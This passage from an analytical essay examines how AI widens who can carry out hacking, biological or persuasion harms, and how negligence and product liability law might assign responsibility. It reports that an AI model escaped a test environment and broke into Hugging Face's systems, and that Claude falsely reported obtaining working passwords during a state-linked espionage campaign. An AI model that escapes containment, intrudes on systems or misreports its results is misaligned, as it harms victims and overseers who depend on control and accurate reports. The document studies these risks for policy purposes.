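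It also becomes harder to tell which body of law applies. American University's *Book Review* describes the book's example of a hacker called OxOmar, who claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israelis online and promised to destroy Israel. A state that did this might be committing an act of war, but it is unclear whether to treat a lone hacker as a war criminal, a terrorist or an ordinary criminal.

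Gabriella Blum had earlier taken the idea to an extreme in the essay "Invisible Threats", which Wittes (2012) excerpted in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*. In her scenario, a man finds a spider in his shower that is actually a tiny robot. It takes a sample of his blood, confirms his identity from his DNA and injects him with an untraceable poison. The business rival who sent it is on holiday in Provence and orders it to destroy itself. Murder law applies to the rival, but investigators can't assume, as they usually would, that the killer was near the victim or that there is a weapon to find.

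Blum argued that such weapons make violence more likely because they spread widely, work at a distance and conceal the attacker. Their spread increases the number of capable actors, while distance and concealment make those actors harder to deter.

### The arithmetic of capable actors

The expected number of attackers is the number of people capable of an attack multiplied by the share of them who are both willing and undeterred. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured that share for any real form of mass violence.

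| Capable people | Share willing and undeterred each year | Expected attackers each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

With a thousand capable people, there is about one attacker a century. With ten million, there are about two a week, although nobody has become more violent and no law has changed. To return to one a century, the share of capable people who attack each year would have to fall to 1 in a billion, so deterrence would have to work 10,000 times better.

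It is hard to see how the law could deter enough people to offset a large rise in the number who are capable of an attack. Suppose that 1 capable person in 1,000 is willing to attack and that the law deters 99 per cent of the willing, so that 1 capable person in 100,000 attacks. To hold the risk steady with ten million capable people, the law would have to deter 999,999 of every million who are willing, up from 990,000. The penalty for mass murder is already about as severe as it can be. If the police catch half of all attackers, perfect policing would only double the chance of punishment. Some attackers also expect to die. In the scenario that opens Wittes's paper, a graduate student recreates smallpox, spreads it and kills himself before anyone knows there has been an attack.

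Others have built the same reasoning into models of how long civilisation might last. The model in Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses one number for how widely biotechnology spreads the power to destroy and another for a society's psychology. Sotos shows that the expected survival time must be less than one divided by their product. Using data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, Sotos estimates humanity's median survival time at decades to centuries.

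*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance every year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If only 2,755 people or organisations had that chance, it would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, so these are not forecasts, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of capable actors.

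In the same paper, however, the median falls from 251 years to 4.2 if just one of the 2,755 has a 15 per cent chance each year instead of one in a million. This means one very dangerous actor can matter more than thousands of nearly harmless ones. The total number of capable people is therefore a poor guide to risk if the police can find the few most dangerous ones, and a better guide if they can't.

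### Why comparing acts hides the change

Suppose the man who used a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network goes on trial. The court will compare his act with earlier break-ins, correctly find that it was the same kind of act, and probably convict him. But the court won't learn from this comparison how many other people could now do the same. Neither side needs that number to win, since it isn't a fact about the defendant. A court could decide every such case correctly while the number of people able to commit the crime rose from a thousand to ten million.

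Reading a court file online is the same act as reading it at the clerk's counter, and the file is public either way. A judge who compares the two acts will see little reason to treat them differently. They differ only in how many people read such files and how many files one person can search in an afternoon.

Balkin warned against this mistake in a 2004 article that Kaminski quotes. Lawyers can always find something in the past that resembles a new technology, so if they assume that only complete novelty matters, they will conclude that nothing important has changed. Balkin suggested asking instead what the technology makes more important or more widespread than before. In Kaminski's example, people had long photographed the ground from aircraft, but cheap drones could make aerial surveillance so common that the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

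Judges can notice difficulty. Kaminski describes work by Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman showing that, before the digital era, courts recognised a privacy interest in records that were technically public but took an unrealistic amount of effort to find. In those cases, though, the difficulty concerned the records in dispute, and the parties could describe it. A court hearing a criminal case has little reason to estimate how many people in the world could attack a hospital. Legislators are freer to consider that question, but the history of American biological weapons law suggests that they also tend to wait for an incident.

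### Whether skill and willingness go together

The arithmetic uses the same rate of misuse for people who newly gain a dangerous skill as for those who already had it, but the rates may differ. Learning microbiology takes years of study among colleagues and usually leads to a career that a person would not want to lose. If those years screen out most people who would misuse the skill, people who get it from a tool without the training will be more likely to misuse it, and the table understates the risk.

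Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed this worry in passages quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and says the unskilled ones might have benefited most from AI that made killing easier. But he also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If the people most willing to attack tend to have the skill already, AI adds less to the danger.

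Past biological attacks provide examples of both. Bruce Ivins was the prime suspect in the anthrax case, although doubts about his guilt remain. He worked in American biodefence and would not have needed AI to teach him. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will but not enough skill. According to Wittes, its members released anthrax spores from a building in Tokyo, tried to release botulinum toxin in parliament and went to Zaire to look for Ebola before they killed twelve people with a nerve gas. With better advice, their biological attacks might have succeeded.

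Even if newcomers are much less willing to attack than experts, their numbers can outweigh the difference. In the third row of the table, ten million people are each a hundred times less likely to attack than the original thousand, but the expected number of attackers is still a hundred times higher. It would stay the same only if each newcomer were 10,000 times less likely to attack. This part of the objection is therefore strongest where AI creates few newcomers, perhaps because an attack still requires a laboratory, money or hands-on experience.

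Outside help can also change a person's willingness to cause harm. Fortune (2017) reported that members of the Islamic State group in Syria used encrypted messages to guide recruits abroad. They helped choose targets, taught bomb-making, and coached recruits who lost their nerve, in some cases until the moment the recruits blew themselves up. An AI model that gave only technical answers would provide part of the help these committed terrorists gave.

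### What defenders gain

The same technologies help people who want to prevent attacks, and there are far more of those people. Wittes called this the one real ray of hope. An individual scientist could do nothing to stop a Soviet nuclear attack, but can help develop a vaccine, notice that a line of research is dangerous or report a suspicious colleague. Governments benefit too. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that AI will strengthen counterterrorism as well as extremists, often at a substantial risk to privacy. Pringle's review of *The Future of Violence* in a military journal similarly suggests that technology may create super-empowered states as well as super-empowered individuals.

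Defence can reduce the share of attacks that succeed or the damage each one does. Cutting the success rate from one attack in two to one in twenty would offset a tenfold rise in attackers, but not a 10,000-fold one. More defenders do not guarantee a better defence, since a hospital may be unable to install their patch in time, and a vaccine developed in weeks might still take months to manufacture and distribute.

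Societies have coped before when weapons became easier to get. The security publication OODA Loop gives the example of dynamite and TNT, which became widely available in the early 1900s. Free countries responded with targeted regulation, better detective work and new social norms, without becoming police states. This is encouraging, and it resembles what Surden recommends, since the regulation replaced a barrier that technology had removed. But explosives have to be made, moved and stored, so inspectors have something to control. An explosive charge also destroys only what is near it, whereas a virus can spread from person to person.

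### What happened after the warnings

Some readers thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. In their book, Wittes and Blum asked readers to imagine billions of people walking around with nuclear weapons in their pockets. *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*, a response in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called it fear-mongering.

So far, the record on biology supports the sceptics. Wittes set the smallpox scenario in 2025, and no individual or small group is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack that year. Large terrorist plots have not become routine either. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports that analysts see the jihadi movement as fractured and unable to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they consider the threats from new technology equally dangerous.

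The predictions about computers were more accurate. Six years after the book appeared, American University's reviewer found that its examples of online sexual extortion already seemed almost pedestrian. Such crimes are easy to repeat against many victims, and many more people want what they offer than want to cause an epidemic. Blum's prediction of insect-sized drones cannot be judged yet, because the estimates in the essay put their arrival at 2030.

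Before 2025, Wittes suggested that if the world reached that year without a major biological attack, it would probably be because the people who wanted one lacked imagination and technical sophistication, not opportunity. On this view, a tool that supplied the missing skill could remove a practical barrier to an attack. The alternative explanation is that very few people want to cause an epidemic, in which case most people who gain skill from AI would never use it that way.

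Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts support Wittes, but a handful of such cases over several decades is also consistent with few people having the motive. Both explanations predict an absence of attacks while the skill is scarce, so that absence cannot decide between them. They differ about what will happen once the skill is common. Surden's theory gives a reason not to be reassured by a quiet past, since practical barriers can fail suddenly. But the theory becomes impossible to refute if every quiet year is attributed to a barrier that is about to fail. Anyone making that argument needs separate evidence that the barrier is getting lower.

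## Who can now do what with AI

Researchers can test whether AI makes a difficult task easier by giving the task to two groups and letting only one use AI. The difference between the groups' results measures the *uplift*, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do the task compared with the tools they already had. People who want to do harm can already search the internet, so the group without AI should be able to search it too.

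The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift has no settled definition, and recommends measuring success at several points in a task, not just at the end. This choice affects how the 2025 trials are interpreted, because they showed more clearly that AI helped people get started than that it helped them finish.

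### Biology

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience took part in an eight-week trial in Massachusetts, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

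Only four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

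The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, any effect in the plausible range is far too small to increase the number of capable people from a thousand to ten million.

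AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and computing tasks related to biosecurity, and compared results using AI and the internet with results using the internet alone. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate. The study had expert scores for four of its eight tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

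Both studies used models of about the same age, so their results probably differ because of the tasks. A model can put knowledge into text, but laboratory work also takes *tacit skill*, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But tacit skill was sometimes a weaker barrier than experts had assumed. They had thought that growing cells would be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

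Obtaining materials is another barrier, which the trial did not test because Hong and colleagues gave everyone an equipped laboratory and supplies. Someone working in secret would have to obtain both, and then complete a whole project instead of separate exercises. AI models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Better models could avoid some of the errors that held people back, such as recommending the wrong supplies, but they may help less with unsteady hands.

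### Breaking into computers

The evidence on hacking changed within a few months. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). RAND asked 157 people with different levels of skill to break into practice systems, and half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

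Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI gave them enough basic knowledge or confidence to continue. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, which slowed them down.

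The same team then gave the challenges to AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave the agents instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a program stopped responding.

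A chatbot advises a person who must still do the work, whereas an agent does the work, so the user's ability matters much less. The number of capable actors then depends mainly on how many people have access to a good enough agent. In the follow-up, the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not test novices. Some beginners would have trouble installing the software, but learning to do that is much easier than learning to break into a network.

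Other evidence suggests that experts gain more. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The company did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. The result is compatible with RAND's, because an agent can raise a novice to a useful level and still do more for an expert who can direct it.

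None of these exercises shows how well AI would do against a defended network. RAND's practice systems had nobody watching for intruders or trying to stop them. AISI's more realistic test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. That network also has no active defenders. The results therefore apply best to neglected systems. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can break into many systems with known but unrepaired flaws "very soon, if not now".

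### Persuasion

Persuasion is usually legal, so the legal question is who can now carry out its harmful forms, such as fraud and covert political campaigns, on a large scale. Doing so used to require recruiting and paying many persuasive people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised donations by about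 21 pence per person, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. When the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with 12 with them. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

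These experiments tested AI against people and did not measure how much people gain from using AI. They are still relevant to who can do what, because the AI held the whole conversation and the person using it needed no talent for argument. A fraudster who once had to hire a hundred good talkers could use software instead.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants had also agreed to the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and were paid for it. A stranger's message has to get past filters and account checks, and the recipient has to care enough to reply. These limits protect people less from fraud than from political persuasion, because a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money has gone.

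### Known attackers working faster

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to spy on companies and government bodies. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), described this as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

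The campaign is weak evidence that AI creates new capable actors, because states already had people who could break into foreign networks. A state-linked group could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, but AI let it do so with less human work. Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Attackers of this type were also already capable.

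AI can help groups that are already capable do more harm by working faster, which is a different problem from a rise in the number of capable actors. If each attack takes a tenth of the labour, a group of the same size can carry out ten times as many. It may also need fewer skilled members, and so have fewer people who might refuse an order or tell the police. This can overwhelm investigators even if the number of groups stays the same.

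Records of misuse may also miss new actors. A developer can monitor how customers use a closed model, and has good reason to investigate an attack on thirty important organisations. But the developer cannot see when a novice uses a downloaded model against a small business, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The small number of documented newcomers therefore does not show that there are few of them.

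### How quickly a capability becomes available to download

Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses control of it and people can remove its safeguards. The time available to prepare is therefore the delay between the first closed model with a given ability and the first downloadable model with the same ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses an index of cyber ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and measures the lag from the day a publicly released closed model first matched the open model's score.

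| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 months |

All three models are Chinese. AISI found that the delay on hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk, but Barry's later figure does not suggest that it is still shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, so scores on public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. As Raschka points out, companies may also reach a given score with private models well before they release anything, so the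 time since a capability first existed can be longer than these figures.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its hacking ability. Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the model's weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Other developers have done less. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

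GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that RAND's team used to solve all its challenges. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the same month RAND published that result. AISI's tests differ from RAND's, but people could probably download a model of comparable ability within months of the closed model's release.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. The model that Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Someone without specialised machines would have to rent them, which leaves a record and involves a supplier who might notice misuse. That protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year.

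### What the falling price changes

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). An OpenAI model from January 2025 could score 75 per cent on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score and more slowly later.

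*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall in the price of a given level of performance, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. Last year's performance gets cheaper while the newest models cost more to run, so a person with little money gets the ability that experts were paying for a year or two ago, not the best that exists.

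These are costs of using a model, so they do not mean that a small group can now train a frontier one. Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, so their rate may not apply to hacking. In AISI's figures for hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost 28 cents a task at its developer's advertised price.

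Lower prices may add few new attackers where the price is already low, since almost anyone could afford the $20 that RAND spent. Lower prices have more effect on the number of attacks, because a person who could afford one attempt at $12.50 could make more than forty at 28 cents. Price may still limit who can do more difficult work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell at Roodman and Bye's rate, after a year it would be under $80.

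### Whether defenders can use the delay

Governments have started to treat the spread of hacking ability as something to prepare for. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious people. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company had released to only a limited group.)

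Defenders can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model, and there are signs that they are doing so. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) noted that emergency teams were under strain but saw this as a sign that the system was working, with more people joining the effort to repair the internet. Lambert expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

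Even a published fix can come too late. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 produced the attacks after the developers had published the fixes but before they had delivered them to users. A six-month delay may be long enough for a large software company but far too short for an organisation that replaces its machines every ten years, so the new attackers will be able to harm the slowest defenders most easily.

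For biology, the equivalent defences take longer to build, but the barriers to attack are also stronger, because a model can write and test an attack program on the computer where it runs but cannot grow a virus there. The case that AI has made more actors capable is therefore strong for simple hacking and large-scale persuasion, but much less certain for biological weapons.

### Builders, users and agents

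People discussing the spread of AI often switch between three changes: in who can build the most capable models, in who can use them, and in what AI agents do without instructions. Each change calls a different legal assumption into question.

Very few firms can build a frontier model. The computing power is also concentrated geographically: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Private companies now decide what to build and when to release it, which challenges the assumption that states will be the first to hold the most dangerous technologies. Treaties on weapons mostly bind states. Concentration helps regulators, who have only a handful of companies to find and inspect, but it also gives those companies power, even if everybody has equal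 access to their models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier of persuasive AI could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

The growing number of users weakens the assumption that there are few capable actors. The small number of builders offers limited protection, because one company that releases a capable open-weight model can supply everyone able to run it. The frontier can therefore become more expensive and more concentrated while the number of people who can do a particular harm rises.

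AI agents raise a different problem when they take harmful steps that nobody requested. In July 2026, for example, an AI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an event adds a capable actor but no person who wanted to do harm, so the earlier calculation about willing attackers does not apply. It also weakens the assumption that somebody chose to commit an intrusion that looks deliberate. The threat of prison cannot deter an agent, and the person who gave it an ordinary task may have had no guilty state of mind. A victim can still look for someone who should have prevented the intrusion, but the developer, the deployer and the user may each have had some control over what the agent could do.

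## Negligence and product liability when many parties contribute to a harm

Someone who uses a downloaded model to destroy a hospital's records owes the hospital compensation, but the hospital may never find him, or he may be unable to pay. Its lawyers will therefore look for someone with money who could have prevented the attack, starting with the model's developer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

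### The five parts of a negligence claim

American courts divide a negligence claim into duty of care, breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable when they assess duty, breach and proximate causation. A defendant who can argue that the harm was unforeseeable therefore has three chances to defeat the claim.

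**Duty.** The claimant must first persuade a judge that the defendant had to take care to protect people like the claimant. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court ruled that the railway owed her no duty because nobody would have foreseen a danger to her. Most states still consider foreseeability at this stage, though Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped. The stage matters because a judge decides duty and can end the case there, while juries usually decide breach and proximate cause.

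The potential victims of a model with millions of anonymous users include almost anyone who relies on a computer, which could count against the hospital. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the same New York court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market their guns carefully. The court was concerned about the large number of possible claimants and the several dealers between the maker and the killer. An AI developer could use the same argument. Taken to its limit, though, the argument would mean that a maker's duty shrinks as its product endangers more people.

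**Breach.** The usual economic test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. More exactly, B should be compared with the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

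The probability of harm rises with the number of users. If each user has a one-in-10-million chance per year of using a model to cause $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $5,000 a year with 1,000 users and $50 million a year with 10 million. If a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent that harm, omitting it is reasonable in the first case and negligent in the second. Under the Hand formula, the required level of care therefore increases as the number of capable actors grows, even if no court or legislature changes the law.

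Nobody has the figures needed to apply the formula. The formula also lets developers cite each other's unprotected models as a reason not to add a safeguard. If 99 in 100 attackers would switch to another model, the safeguard prevents only $500,000 of harm a year and is no longer worth its $2 million cost. Every developer can make this argument as long as the others leave their models unprotected.

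To prove factual causation, the hospital must show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Uplift trials measure something close to this. The hospital's case is strongest if the attacker was a novice who could not have broken in with other tools, and weakest if he belonged to a state-linked group that was already capable. The availability of other models also weakens the case, because a novice who could have downloaded an equally good model did not need this one.

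The hospital may not know which model the attacker used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a man who could not prove whose shot had hit him, and California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his had not. Abungu cites the case as a precedent for shifting the burden of proof when the defendants' own conduct has made the evidence hard to get. But both hunters had been careless and both were in court, whereas the attacker might have used any of a dozen models, some from careful developers and others from firms that an American court cannot reach.

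**Proximate cause.** The injury must also be of the same general kind as the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. The parties often disagree about how to describe the injury. A developer will say that nobody could have predicted this particular sequence of commands, while the hospital will say that anyone could have predicted a break-in.

Negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but it compensates purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer would have no negligence claim because the developer had no duty to prevent that sort of loss. A patient who suffers a stroke because the hospital's records are missing has a much better claim than a clinic that loses a week's income.

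This limit is a problem for AI because the evidence of new capable actors is strongest for simple hacking and large-scale persuasion, where much of the harm is financial. The losses may also be too small to sue over. If a fraudster uses AI to take $200 from each of 100,000 people, the total is $20 million, but a lawyer would cost each victim more than the $200 they could recover.

### When a supplier answers for a stranger's crime

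People generally have no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes, but they may be liable if their own carelessness helps a criminal. For example, a driver leaves the keys in an unlocked car, and a thief steals it and hits a pedestrian. Courts disagree about whether the pedestrian can sue the driver. Most will hold someone liable for carelessly enabling another person's wrongdoing that was reasonably foreseeable, but some require the wrongdoing to have been especially foreseeable.

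A crime committed after the defendant's careless act is an *intervening cause*. It becomes a *superseding cause*, which ends the defendant's liability, if it was too far outside what the defendant should have expected. Judges once treated almost any deliberate crime as superseding. They now generally make an exception when the risk of that very crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's flat can still be liable for a resulting burglary, even though the burglar chose to steal.

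After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued manufacturers of the kind of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made the fertiliser harder to turn into an explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It reasoned that the fertiliser was safe for farming, that the bombers had turned it into something else, and that a few earlier bombings did not make this one foreseeable.

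Part of that reasoning depends on such crimes being rare. If AI lets many more people commit a crime, the crime becomes less surprising and a court has less reason to call it a superseding cause. AI developers have also published test results and warnings about what their models could help criminals do. Axios says no other industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could write working attacks would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It could still argue that it owed the victim no duty or had taken every reasonable precaution.

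A supplier is more likely to be liable if it knows that a particular customer is dangerous. Under the doctrine of *negligent entrustment*, a person who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend is liable if the friend crashes. The developer of a closed model might be similarly liable if it keeps serving an account that has repeatedly asked for help breaking into hospitals. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have this knowledge about the people who download them, so a claimant would have to show that the release itself was careless. The claimant could argue, for example, that the developer should have tested the model first or reduced its hacking ability, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

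Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot had helped users plan several killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Because a misleading marketing claim concerns what the company told its customers, the state may be able to win it without proving that any particular killing would not have happened without ChatGPT. The family of a murder victim would have to prove that in a negligence suit.

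### Whether a model is a product, and when it is defective

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded bicycle frame. The seller is liable for such a defect even after taking every care. Manufacturing defects matter little for AI because copies of a model are normally identical.

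It is still uncertain whether any of this applies to AI. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and service suppliers are normally liable only for negligence.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the most important early ruling. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The negligence claim also survived, and Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged it had contributed to the underlying technology.

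The ruling is encouraging for claimants, but its authority is limited. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Garcia alleged that the service had harmed its own user, so the hospital would need a court to extend the ruling to a victim who never used the model and to a harm that a criminal chose to cause.

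Design defects are harder to identify in a general-purpose model than in a bicycle. The Third Restatement of 1998, an influential summary of product liability law, normally requires a claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that this requirement made liability for design defects more like negligence than strict liability. Garcia could point to age checks as an alternative. The hospital would have to describe a model that refuses to help attackers but still helps the people who protect hospitals, even though both groups ask it to find the same flaws.

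Some states instead consider whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide plainly fails that test. A model that helps a hacker break into a hospital's network has done what its user expected, so the hospital would have to persuade the court to consider the expectations of people who never used the model.

### The new European rules

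The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI, is a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided that the claimant shows this is likely.

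Under the directive, a company also cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The maker of a defective program, for example, owes just as much if a hacker exploited the defect. But the claimant must still prove the defect, and a court would have to decide whether a capable model without adequate safeguards is defective, given its reasonably foreseeable uses.

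Under these rules, the hospital would have no claim. Only individuals can sue, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because of the missing records could sue, though the causal chain from the model to the injury would be long. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the directive as making compensation easier for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model would probably be exempt. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

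Companies can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it, so they are likely to use this defence often.

### Why a firm may ignore a harm it cannot pay for

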